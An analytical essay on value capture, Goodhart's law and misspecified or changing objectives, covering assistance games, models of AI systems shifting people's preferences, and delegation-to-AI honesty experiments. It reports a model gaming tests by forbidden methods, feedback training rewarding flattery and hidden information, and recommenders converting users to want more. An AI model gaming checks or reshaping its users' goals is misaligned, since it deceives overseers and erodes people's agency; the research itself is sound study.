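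Games offer the same pleasure, and in his book *The Score* (January 2026), Nguyen asks why scores are enjoyable in games and so often deadening elsewhere. His answer depends on what he calls striving play, in which a player takes up a goal, such as getting a ball through a hoop, for the sake of the struggle. The goal is to score, but the purpose is to have an absorbing afternoon. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, the difference depends on who controls the score. A player who dislikes a game can stop, but an employee who ignores her targets may lose her job. Even though Nguyen understands the danger, he still catches himself wanting to reduce his child's screen time, although his own figure once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet.

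In the book, Nguyen also traces the cause further back. He said in an interview, Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), that he had set out to write about algorithms and gamification, which adds points and rankings to activities that are not games. He came to see both as the latest step in a 400-year expansion of bureaucratic record-keeping. He now calls the difference between what is important and what a bureaucracy can easily track "the gap".

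A reader's notes, *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, describe another of the book's arguments. Some people, whom Nguyen calls compromisers, talk in metrics to get things done but keep their own values. Others have adopted the metrics completely. If the second group does better at work, its members gain power and promote the same metrics. A profession could then come to serve a different goal without any of its members changing their minds, because those who cared about something else didn't gain power. A researcher who looked only at the profession as a whole would mistake this for a change in what people want.

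### Goodhart's law

Critics of targets often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the usual modern version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

One form of the effect needs no misbehaviour at all. Let G be how much a book is worth to the library's readers and M its loans, both counted from the average and in the same units, and suppose that

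M = G + ε,

where ε is luck, such as a mention on television. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected worth of a book with loans m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ε),

where σ²_G and σ²_ε are the variances of worth and luck. If the variances are equal, a book that scores 40 above average in loans is on average only 20 above average in worth. The board that buys the top of the list gets good books, though less good than the loans suggest. Worse results follow when someone finds a way to raise M without raising G, for example by renewing every loan automatically and counting each renewal.

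In both cases the board's goal can stay unchanged. Goodhart's law is about the relation between a measure and a goal, so it describes a kind of mistranslation, while value capture is about the person who has the goal. Either can happen without the other. A board that discovers the automatic renewals, is annoyed and drops the target has experienced Goodhart's law without a change in its values. A man who took up walking for his health may come to want only the steps, even while his steps and health keep rising together for years. His measure still works, so the change in him will show only when walking and health conflict, such as when a doctor tells him to rest his knees.

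They do more damage together. As a remedy for failing proxies, Neth considers pursuing the proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This works only if somebody can still tell that things are getting worse. A board that has come to want loans for their own sake will see rising loans as success and have no reason to stop.

### What a machine adds to a written target

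People set written targets long before they had computers, but conventional software, unlike a clerk, needs an explicit objective before it can start. Librarians can work for a century under a charter that only requires them to serve their readers. Once the board has had to produce a number for the software, that number is available to anyone who asks how the library is doing, which is the situation in Nguyen's second condition.

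Software also does not quietly correct for a bad target, as a good cook or clerk does. A librarian told to maximise loans would probably still buy a few books about the town, even if few people borrowed them, and readers would be better off. Neth adds that AI systems are often trained very intensively to maximise a proxy, and that a system used across the world can do far more harm with a bad proxy than one person can. But exact obedience also makes a bad target easier to notice, because nobody softens its effects.

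The software then reports results in terms of the objective, so its monthly report counts loans but not people who went home without what they came for. Nguyen makes a similar point about the Fitbit, which presents its step count as a score to beat as well as information. Users can't change how such a device counts, and he suggests that those who rely on it have extended their minds to include a standard of value that other people designed.

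These arguments apply less well to language models. The need to state a goal as a number weakens most, since the board can now give its instructions in plain words. But much of the pressure for numbers has always come from people. A council that funds twenty libraries will want to compare them, whatever instructions their software accepts.

Language models partly weaken the argument about silent corrections. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may well guess that a library should keep books about its own town. But in METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got a passing score by methods that its instructions ruled out, which is a reason not to count on such guesses. An agent can also report in prose and mention a reader's complaint, provided that it picks out what the board would want to know.

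Language models might cause capture in a new way, because Nguyen's conditions don't require a number. If an agent helping the board plan sums up the members' half-formed wishes as "increase community engagement," they may adopt the phrase because it is clear and easy to repeat at meetings. Thousands of other libraries might get much the same phrase. Or the agent might ask good questions and help the members work out a goal that suits their town. Finding out which happens more often would take experiments, since neither Winner's argument nor Nguyen's settles it.

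### Stating a goal as a way to improve it

Many goals deserve scrutiny. A library board that has to decide how much weight to give large-print books may discover that it has been spending almost nothing on readers with poor sight, and be ashamed. The hide, an old English measure of land, had a similar weakness, because only local people could apply it and they could use it to favour their friends. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made a legal version of this argument in "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018). An employer who uses an algorithm has to specify which outcome it should predict and from what data, and a court can examine those choices much more easily than a manager's private reasons for turning someone down.

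Nguyen accepts part of this. 99% Invisible reports his example of the New York police, whose leaders could not tell which precincts were doing well. They introduced simple figures for arrests and closed cases, which at first exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Nguyen admits that he learned the story from *The Wire*, a television drama set in Baltimore, so it illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it.

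Stating a goal seems to help while people are still examining what they have written down, and to cause trouble once they stop examining it but keep pursuing it. In his class on technology and design ethics, for example, Nguyen lets students devise their own grading system, and he values the result less than their arguments about what an education is for. He and his critics both think that having to state an objective can change what people want, but they disagree about how often the change is for the better.

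### Scores that people game without believing in them

The officers who wrote speeding tickets knew the difference between the figures and the job and exploited it, so they had surely not come to see tickets as the purpose of policing. In much of what looks like capture, people may likewise be doing what their employers reward without changing their values. Nguyen says this of the administrators of American law schools, who had to follow a magazine's rankings whatever they valued themselves. If that is all that is happening, people's goals have not been replaced, and the remedy is to reward something else.

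Nguyen replies that people also chase scores when nobody pays them to. No employer made the couple on holiday count steps, and he cites governments that worked to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index although no concrete reward depended on it. The second example is weaker than it looks, because a high place on a famous list brings prestige, which governments wanted before the index existed. A better test would remove the audience as well as the reward, since someone who still pursues a score that nobody else will ever see probably wants the score itself.

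### Capture or a considered change of mind

People sometimes have good reasons to want something simpler than they used to. Neither Winner nor Nguyen gives a reliable way to tell this from capture. Winner refused to say that advertising creates false wants, since people really do want an automatic garage door. He said instead that such wants are not autonomous, because a large technical system needed people to have them. But he conceded that all wants depend on what a society has available, so he could claim only that deliberate manipulation had become much greater than before.

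Nguyen's more definite test is whether the person sometimes steps back and judges the measure by her fuller values. This test fails if the measure has already changed those values. An academic who reviews her career once a year by her citations is reflecting but is still captured. Nguyen thinks boredom and dread can warn people that their values fit them badly, as happened to him on the rock face. But he observes that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted, and such people would get no warning.

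A runner might take up the sport to relax, think about it for a year, and then want above all to finish a marathon in under three hours. If she takes that target unchanged from other runners and it dominates her running, she meets Nguyen's definition of capture. Nguyen could accept this, because he does not hold that capture is always bad, but then calling her captured does not show whether she has made a mistake. It would help to know whether she can say what she gave up for the target, and whether she would drop it if the training stopped giving her whatever she now runs for. Her answers would be more convincing if someone had asked her the same questions before she bought a running watch.

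## Mathematical models of a wrongly stated goal and of a goal that changes

It is hard to say how far a runner's aims have changed if nobody recorded them before she bought the watch. A mathematical model avoids this problem because the modeller writes the goal down as a formula. The modeller can keep the formula fixed and calculate how much is lost when the objective is badly stated, or let the formula change and see how the loss changes.

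### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about more things than she tells a machine. The state of the world is a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each attribute she cares about. Her utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ also has a minimum value bᵢ. She gives the machine a proxy utility that depends on fewer than n attributes, and it moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can be.

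If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The person may hardly mind this if the floor is tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. The machine then ends below u, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever route the machine takes. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds.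 Each further unit of an attribute brings less utility for the resources it takes, until it brings almost none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer has the software optimize only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, so the early results would please the designer, but it then levels off and drops below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

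In this model, U does not change over time. The person always wants the same things in the same proportions, so every loss comes from stating the goal wrongly.

### The library's budget in numbers

Suppose the library's board has 100 units of money to split between popular books, L, and reference works, R, and that the value of a split is

V = √L + √R.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on either kind of book adds less value than the one before. Software that maximises loans spends everything on popular books and produces a value of √100 = 10. An even split produces 2√50 ≈ 14.14, the highest value possible, so the software falls short by 4.14.

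Reference works fall to their minimum of zero, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts. Their theorem about unlimited loss does not apply, because a library cannot own fewer than zero reference works. If the board starts with 20 units on popular books and 80 on reference works, the value rises from 13.42 to 14.14 as the software shifts money to popular books, then falls. It returns to 13.42 when the split reaches 80 to 20, and any further shift leaves the library worse off than at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting how hard a machine optimises. Such a limit would help here if the board knew where to set it.

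The goal can also change. If k is the weight the board puts on reference works, then V = √L + k√R. The best split gives popular books 100/(1 + k²) units and is worth 10√(1 + k²). With k = 1, this is the even split again. If k falls to one half, the best split is 80 units for popular books and 20 for reference works, worth 11.18. The software still spends everything on popular books and produces 10, so it now falls short by 1.18 instead of 4.14.

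The error has fallen by more than 70%, although nobody has changed the software and the shelves are the same. If k fell to zero, which is pure replacement, there would be no error.

| Split (popular / reference) | Value when k = 1 | Value when k = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 80 / 20 | 13.42 | 11.18 |
| 64 / 36 | 14.00 | 11.00 |
| 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 10.61 |

If an auditor asks the board whether it is satisfied, the board will answer based on the right-hand column. But by the weights it had when it bought the software, it is losing as much as ever. If the board notices the remaining shortfall and rewrites its instruction to suit its new goal, it will move to 80 to 20, which by its old weights is only 0.73 short of the best split. With these numbers, the bad instruction does far more harm than the changed goal, though a larger fall in k would reverse that.

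### A machine that is unsure of the objective

The software in these examples treats its proxy as the person's complete goal. In an assistance game, the machine instead starts with a range of objectives the person might have and narrows it by watching what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern and colleagues, who had called them "hidden-goal MDPs". A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step action in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken.

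In the game, a person and a machine act in a world whose state is s. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, but both players know the prior probability of each value. Both receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_M; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_M the machine's. Because they share the reward, the person has an incentive to teach and the machine has an incentive to learn, without anyone having to program either behaviour.

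In the library, θ is the weight k. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to k = 1 and k = ½. Its best choice is then the split for the average weight of 0.75, which is 64 to 36. If the board's true weight is 1, this split is worth 14.00, which is 0.14 below the best possible value; if it is ½, the shortfall is 0.18. Allowing for uncertainty about the weight therefore removes most of the error, even before the software has learned anything.

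Learning from the board's requests removes more. Suppose a board with k = 1 asks for a reference work in 80% of months, and a board with k = ½ does so in 40%. A single request raises the probability that k = 1 from a half to two thirds, and the software moves to a split of about 59 to 41. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the machine should infer from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting. A board that requests reference works to teach the software gives different evidence from one that requests them only when a reader complains.

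Earlier researchers mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a grid. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and describes this as closer to the range of goals people have when they work with an assistant.

The definition from 2016 describes θ as static. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published ten years later, likewise draws θ once, together with the first state of the world, and only the state changes afterwards. This assumption can make software slow to recognise a change in goals. Suppose the library's board asks for a reference work ten months running, which brings the odds in favour of k = 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. New members then take over, the weight drops to one half and the requests stop. A month without a request is three times as likely from a board with the lower weight,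 but the software attributes the new board's behaviour to an unusual period under the old weight until seven such months have passed and the lower weight becomes more probable in its estimate.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a fixed preference by letting the person have a different one in each of T rounds. The assistant sees only what the person does. The whole sequence of preferences is set before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter it. The model can therefore represent a board whose retiring members are replaced by people with different tastes, but not a board that cares less about reference works because it has spent three years reading the software's loan reports.

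### Goals that the machine can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the dynamic reward MDP, θ can change at every step. The probability of the next state and next θ, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), depends on the current state s, the current θ and the machine's action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person can score the same event well at one time and badly at another. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best under every θ that the person could reach.

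The main example is Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Each Bob wants his own preference followed even if his beliefs later change, so the original Bob wants never to see such material and the converted Bob wants always to see it.

To claim that a machine influenced someone, a researcher has to specify how the person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the path that θ takes under the machine's policy with its path when the machine does nothing, and count any difference as influence. They admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define for a real system.

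Their θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, which is a drawback for studying whether delegation changes goals. The model shows what can follow when people's judgements change, but it does not distinguish a change caused by a new goal from one caused by better information.

### Whose preferences should count

If θ can change, a designer has to decide which θ the machine should serve. Carroll and colleagues examined eight standards for making this choice and found a serious failure in each.

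One standard scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, so the machine maximises the sum of r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ). This rewards the machine for making people easier to please. Showing Bob his first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he still objects, but each one after that scores 100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and no way back from the second. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this standard.

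The strength of the incentive can depend on how value is measured. Suppose a library's software can only buy popular books, and the result is worth 10 however much weight the board gives to reference works. If the software is rated on raw value, it gains nothing by lowering that weight. But if the board rates it by how close it comes to the best result the board can imagine, lowering the weight from 1 to one half raises the rating from 71% to 89%. Training on those ratings would reward software for getting the board to care less about reference works.

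One reason to judge everything by the person's last preferences is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. This standard is also more permissive, because it ignores the person's earlier objections, and the machine converts Bob even if it has only one step to act in. Carroll and colleagues compare it with the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people read several answers and then say which they prefer. Such training can reward a model for flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

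The opposite choice is to keep the initial preferences, θ₀, throughout. If an AI therapist learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them. Retraining it from time to time may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. This standard also allows the machine to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he was living it. A machine that follows his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every step at −10.

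Carroll and colleagues also tried to avoid choosing between earlier and later selves:

- The machine can serve the preferences the person would have had without it. This leaves room for ordinary growth, but gives the machine no reason to help the person improve on that path, and it would still push the poet into his unhappy career.
- A stricter version forbids the machine to alter that path at all. In most of their examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing.
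- The machine can look only one step ahead. It then lacks time for slow persuasion, but clickbait pays off in a single step. A longer view reveals that clickbait costs trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and also makes Bob's conversion worthwhile.
- Someone can pick one θ as the correct one. This works if the choice is right, but making that choice is the original problem.

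By the last standard, the machine may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction for every θ that the person could reach. Among the policies that meet this condition, it must choose one that no other policy can improve on for one θ without doing worse for another.

In the library example, whether this helps depends on the starting budget. If the money starts at 20 for popular books and 80 for reference works, a board with k = 1 and a board with k = ½ both gain from a move to the even split. The k = 1 board would stop there, while the k = ½ board would continue until popular books received 80, and the standard accepts any point between. If the library starts at the even split, however, the k = 1 board already has the budget it prefers and would veto every change. The software would then have to leave the budget alone, however much the present board wanted to shift it.

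These examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assumed complete knowledge of how preferences change, which strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when there is nothing left to learn about the person. They noticed that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers describe a different situation. If the example involved music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, few people would object to the machine arranging them. The formulas are identical in both cases, so deciding which changes are legitimate requires something outside them. Nguyen's account of value capture has the same problem.

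### Does serving people's intent reduce their agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, made the stronger claim that advanced AI systems will tend to narrow what people want even when the systems are truthful, don't seek power and do what people intend. They define agency as the worthwhile goals a person will be able to choose and achieve in the future. They write it as F = Σ f(gᵢ), where gᵢ is a goal open to her and f(gᵢ) is a rating based on how much the goal contributes to her well-being and how capable she is of reaching it.

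They define an intent-aligned system as one that picks the action it expects the person to rate most highly, given what she intends. They argue that people's intentions respond to their surroundings, including the advice they receive, and that people are poor at noticing when they lose control, because they can still feel in control afterwards. They conclude that a system optimised to satisfy people's wants will tend to simplify those wants, since simple, predictable ones are easier to satisfy, and that the people concerned will approve.

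They illustrated this with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options. In the first, the options pay 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each pays 1 on average. A learning program observes the person choose at random 10,000 times and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It should favor none of them, but it ranked them top 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because its estimates of the riskier options vary more. In the next simulation, random outside events raise and lower how much the person values each option, and her choices stay fairly well spread over the four.

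Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI system that recommends the option it estimates she values most and nudges up the value she places on that option. The nudge is 0.005 times the size of the random pushes. Over time, she comes to choose a single option almost exclusively.

The nudge is a weak point in the argument because the programmers put it in. The system did not learn to change the person's values to earn more approval, which is the tendency the simulation was supposed to illustrate. Given the nudge, the outcome is less surprising than its size suggests. Ten thousand independent random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel out and typically leave a total of around 100, while ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. A human adviser or an advertisement that always pushed the same way would have a similar effect, so the result does not depend on the system being aligned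 with the person's intent.

Mitelut and colleagues also tried a system that used the person's original values and never updated them. The narrowing slowed but did not stop. This system still had the built-in nudge, so the result is not clear evidence against relying on initial preferences.

In the simulation, the person's total reward was significantly higher with the AI system's influence than without it, because she had come to value the option she kept receiving. An evaluation based on her satisfaction would have counted the loss of three options as an improvement. The library board's shrinking error of 1.18 has the same cause.

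As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems maximise agency as a separate term alongside the person's evaluation, with a penalty for each goal that becomes less available. In their simulation they capped how far the system could shift the value of an option, and the options remained available, a result they call trivial. In a real system someone would have to write down f, so agency would become another stated objective that could also be wrongly specified. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a working list, and concede that a full calculation for everybody affected may be intractable. They also accept that needs such as food and sleep are hard to alter, so their argument applies mainly to goals that are easier to change.

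The simulations support the conclusion that a very weak effect can become a large one if recommendations steadily raise the value people place on whatever the system recommends and nobody counts the options lost. Only experiments with people can show whether recommendations work this way.

### Designs that keep an objective open to revision

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered letting the person update the proxy. At regular intervals she looks at the state of the world, then gives the machine a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the machine could sacrifice a huge amount of something she forgot to mention for a tiny gain in something she did mention. Her only safe move is then to switch it off immediately.

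The guarantee is stronger if the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in the proxy. If the person then names the attributes that currently bring her the most utility per unit of resources, each sufficiently small step makes her better off, as long as the machine does not change the world too quickly for her to react. Wiener also worried about this speed. If the machine can also leave every unnamed attribute exactly as it was, and she keeps naming the attributes with the highest and lowest return, the process ends at the best state available to her.

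In the library example, a board that starts with 20 units on popular books and 80 on reference works gains twice as much from an extra unit of popular books as from an extra unit of reference works. It tells the software to buy more popular books, checks the results each month, and stops at an even split, where the returns are equal. But each check uses the board's weights at the time. If k falls to one half along the way, the members will continue until they reach 80 units on popular books and 20 on reference works, and they will find nothing wrong. Regular revision corrects a mistranslated goal, but it also follows a change in the board's weights without showing the board that they have changed.

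*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a design that would leave such a sign, called "branch and compare goals". The system keeps working towards the goal that the responsible people have authorised, while the designers set up branches with different goals or priorities and simulate the results of pursuing each. The participants compare the results and record their reasons for any revision they propose. They may reject every branch. A new goal takes effect only after the proper body has approved it and someone has checked it against the relevant constraints, so a remark in conversation with the system cannot quietly change what it does.

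Zhu and colleagues imagine a community choosing between local energy schemes. Its members at first favour the highest output, but may come to care more about preserving land once they see what each scheme involves. The forecasting model and its assumptions stay the same in every branch, so a change in the forecasts cannot cause a change of priority, which is useful for both research and government. Members may still learn from the forecasts themselves. Zhu and colleagues would test participants' understanding of the choice by asking them to explain the trade-off in an unfamiliar alternative and to give a fair account of a reason for the opposite view. They would not count agreement with the final decision as evidence of understanding.

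Comparing branches takes time, which may not be worth it for small, reversible decisions. Whoever selects and words the branches can also steer the result, so Zhu and colleagues want contrasting presentations and a right to add alternatives. Some parts of the pattern already exist in other tools. Google's What-If Tool lets users change how heavily false positives count relative to false negatives and see how a classifier's results change. LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, can copy an agent's saved state and run it along another path, though replaying a path may repeat actions that affect the outside world. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the pattern only by reasoning through invented cases, and they note that an ordinary planning assistant with version records and an approval process might work as well.

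The pattern also leaves Carroll and colleagues' question open, since a board can authorise a goal that its software led it to want. Much depends on when the board recorded the goal it uses as a baseline. If it first writes down its weights after three years with the software, the "current" branch may already contain k = ½, and the comparison will not reveal the earlier value. If it recorded k = 1 before the software arrived, it can compare the two. Moving from the even split to 80 to 20 would be a loss of 0.73 by the old weights and a gain of 0.57 by the new ones, and the members would have to say why they now prefer the new ones.

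## Experiments in which people instruct a machine to act for them

Experimenters don't need a record of how people weighed their goals before if they randomly assign some people to do a task themselves and others to have a machine do it. The first group indicates what the second would have done without a machine. In most of these experiments, participants weigh money for themselves against honesty or fairness to someone else. The results conflict. In one series of studies, people asked machines to cheat more than people cheated on their own, while in another, people programmed machines to be fairer than people were when they acted directly.

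### Reporting die rolls through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of dishonesty. Participants saw and reported ten die rolls, one at a time, and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned a bonus of 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, which gave participants less privacy than a real die and tends to make people more honest.

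Study 1 had 597 participants, all from the United States, whom the experimenters assigned at random to four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The other three had a machine report for them and instructed it in different ways:

- With rules, participants stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The reports in one set were honest, those in another were always six, and those in the last were sometimes too high.
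- With a goal, they set a dial that had seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Study 2 had 801 participants, and those in the three machine groups could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and the results for those groups include only the participants who used it.

| Who reported the rolls | People, Study 1 / Study 2 | Honest | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
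|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 / 205 | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A machine with rules | 142 / 104 | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine with training data | 150 / 103 | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine with a goal dial | 153 / 99 | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted less honesty with training data and the dial, because both let people get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to lie. They had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules. Study 2 closely replicated the result, but the same team ran it and recruited through the same website, so it is weaker support than a replication by another team.

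### Honesty on a seven-point dial

The 15% figure depends on what counts as honest. Köbis and colleagues counted dial users as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy". They treated the five middle positions as partial cheating and the far end as full cheating. The machine changed individual reports at random until they added up to the total for the chosen position, which was between 35 and 60. If the positions were evenly spaced, one step away from accuracy would have added about four cents.

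The same standard applied to people who reported their own rolls, since any total above 35 made them partial cheats. But the dial made it easier to miss the standard by accident. Someone who picked a position at random would meet it one time in seven (14%), almost exactly the rate in the dial groups. Someone who reports her own rolls without much thought will probably copy the number on the screen. The labels also present accuracy and profit as reasonable aims to balance, and neither mentions false reports. A participant who moved the dial one step may not have thought she was asking for a lie.

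Choosing the far end of the dial is a less ambiguous sign of cheating than choosing a middle position. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press statement about the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users cheated to the fullest extent. They made up roughly 28% to 44% of everyone who used the dial, two to three times what random choice would produce. Among people who reported their own rolls, only about 5% cheated at all. Even if every middle position counted as honest, cheating would be at least 23 percentage points more common with the dial.

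Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported numbers directly, which requires no cut-off, and their main findings held. The findings also held with the labels changed to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". So the coding makes the drop in honesty look larger than a more lenient standard would, but a large drop remains.

### Instructions in plain language

The dial and the training data have no close equivalent among human helpers, so Studies 1 and 2 cannot separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of an unusual way of giving instructions. Study 3 used written instructions for both human and machine agents. In random order, each of the 390 participants reported ten rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a human agent and wrote another for a chatbot. The experimenters then picked one of the three at random to determine the participant's bonus. At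 the end, participants stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report.

Participants said that 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules and far below the rates with training data or the dial. GPT-4 classified 26% of the instructions this way, and human raters classified 40%, mostly because they saw more partial cheating. Instructions for people and instructions for machines did not differ significantly under any of the three classifications. In the participants' own classification, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise about 12% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.12). A sample of 390 people could still miss a small difference.

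A small difference between the human agent and the chatbot did appear in Study 4, which used taxes instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The experimenters checked that participants strongly supported the charity, so cheating took money from a cause they liked. Each participant again acted both personally and through two agents, one human and one chatbot. On average, participants wanted the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and the chatbot to declare 82.9% (p = 0.001).

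This is the clearest evidence of reweighting in these studies. The same people, with the same stakes and the same kind of text box, gave a little more weight to their own money when a machine would make the declaration. Köbis and colleagues note that even two percentage points would matter to a national tax authority. However, the difference was measured from what people afterwards said they had intended. Ratings of the instructions themselves, whether by people or by GPT-4, showed no significant difference. The analysis also covers only 695 of the 993 people recruited. The experimenters removed 41 probable bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to apply the tax or change its rate.

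People can also delegate by choosing an agent whose past behavior they like. In a supplementary study, participants saw how various human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls, then picked one. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Participants didn't have to write instructions or set a dial, so the interface is a less likely explanation for this difference.

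### Fairer offers through an agent

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, found an effect in the other direction. They asked whether people decide differently when they "program" an agent, by which they meant giving it high-level instructions, not writing code. Their main test was the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives some money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders usually reject offers of about 20%. In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps her share even if the responder refuses.

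de Melo and colleagues ran four experiments:

- Proposers in the two games offered more when they acted through an agent than when they dealt with the other player directly.
- Responders who faced unfair offers were more likely to reject them through an agent.
- Responders who had no agent, but considered every possible offer and stated their answers beforehand, also accepted fewer unfair offers than those who responded in the moment.
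- In a longer negotiation over several issues, against an opponent who always made unfair offers, people who had programmed an agent were less likely to reach a deal.

The impunity game helps explain the larger offers. In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer might offer more because she fears a refusal, but in the impunity game she keeps her share even if the responder refuses. De Melo and colleagues conclude that programming leads people to take a broader view and follow the norm of fairness more closely. Following this norm doesn't always make anyone better off. A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing, and the negotiators who used agents lost deals they might have made in person.

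The experiment without an agent is the most informative about the machine's role. If people become just as strict when they only decide in advance, the effect doesn't require a machine. Programming an agent has this effect because it makes people decide in advance, and a library board that wrote a full set of buying rules for a new clerk might change in the same way.

In the longer journal version, de Melo and colleagues also found that people were less fair towards somebody who was represented by an agent. If both sides use agents, this effect counteracts people's tendency to be fairer when they act through one. They also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In some, people's agents behaved as the people themselves did, but in a negotiation study by Barbara Grosz and colleagues, people were more demanding through an agent than in person.

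*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) later extended the favourable result to cars. When their own interest conflicted with the collective interest, people cooperated more when programming an autonomous vehicle than when driving themselves.

### A game with a shared risk

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied groups that had to avoid a common loss. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses all of it.

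Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents, labeled only with letters, to play the whole game for them. Three of the agents each gave a fixed amount every round, one gave only when the others had given little in the previous round, and one gave only when the others had given enough. Other participants set their own agent's rules, including its first contribution and how it would respond to the rest of the group. Both kinds of participant made a single decision before the game and then watched.

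| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Customised agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

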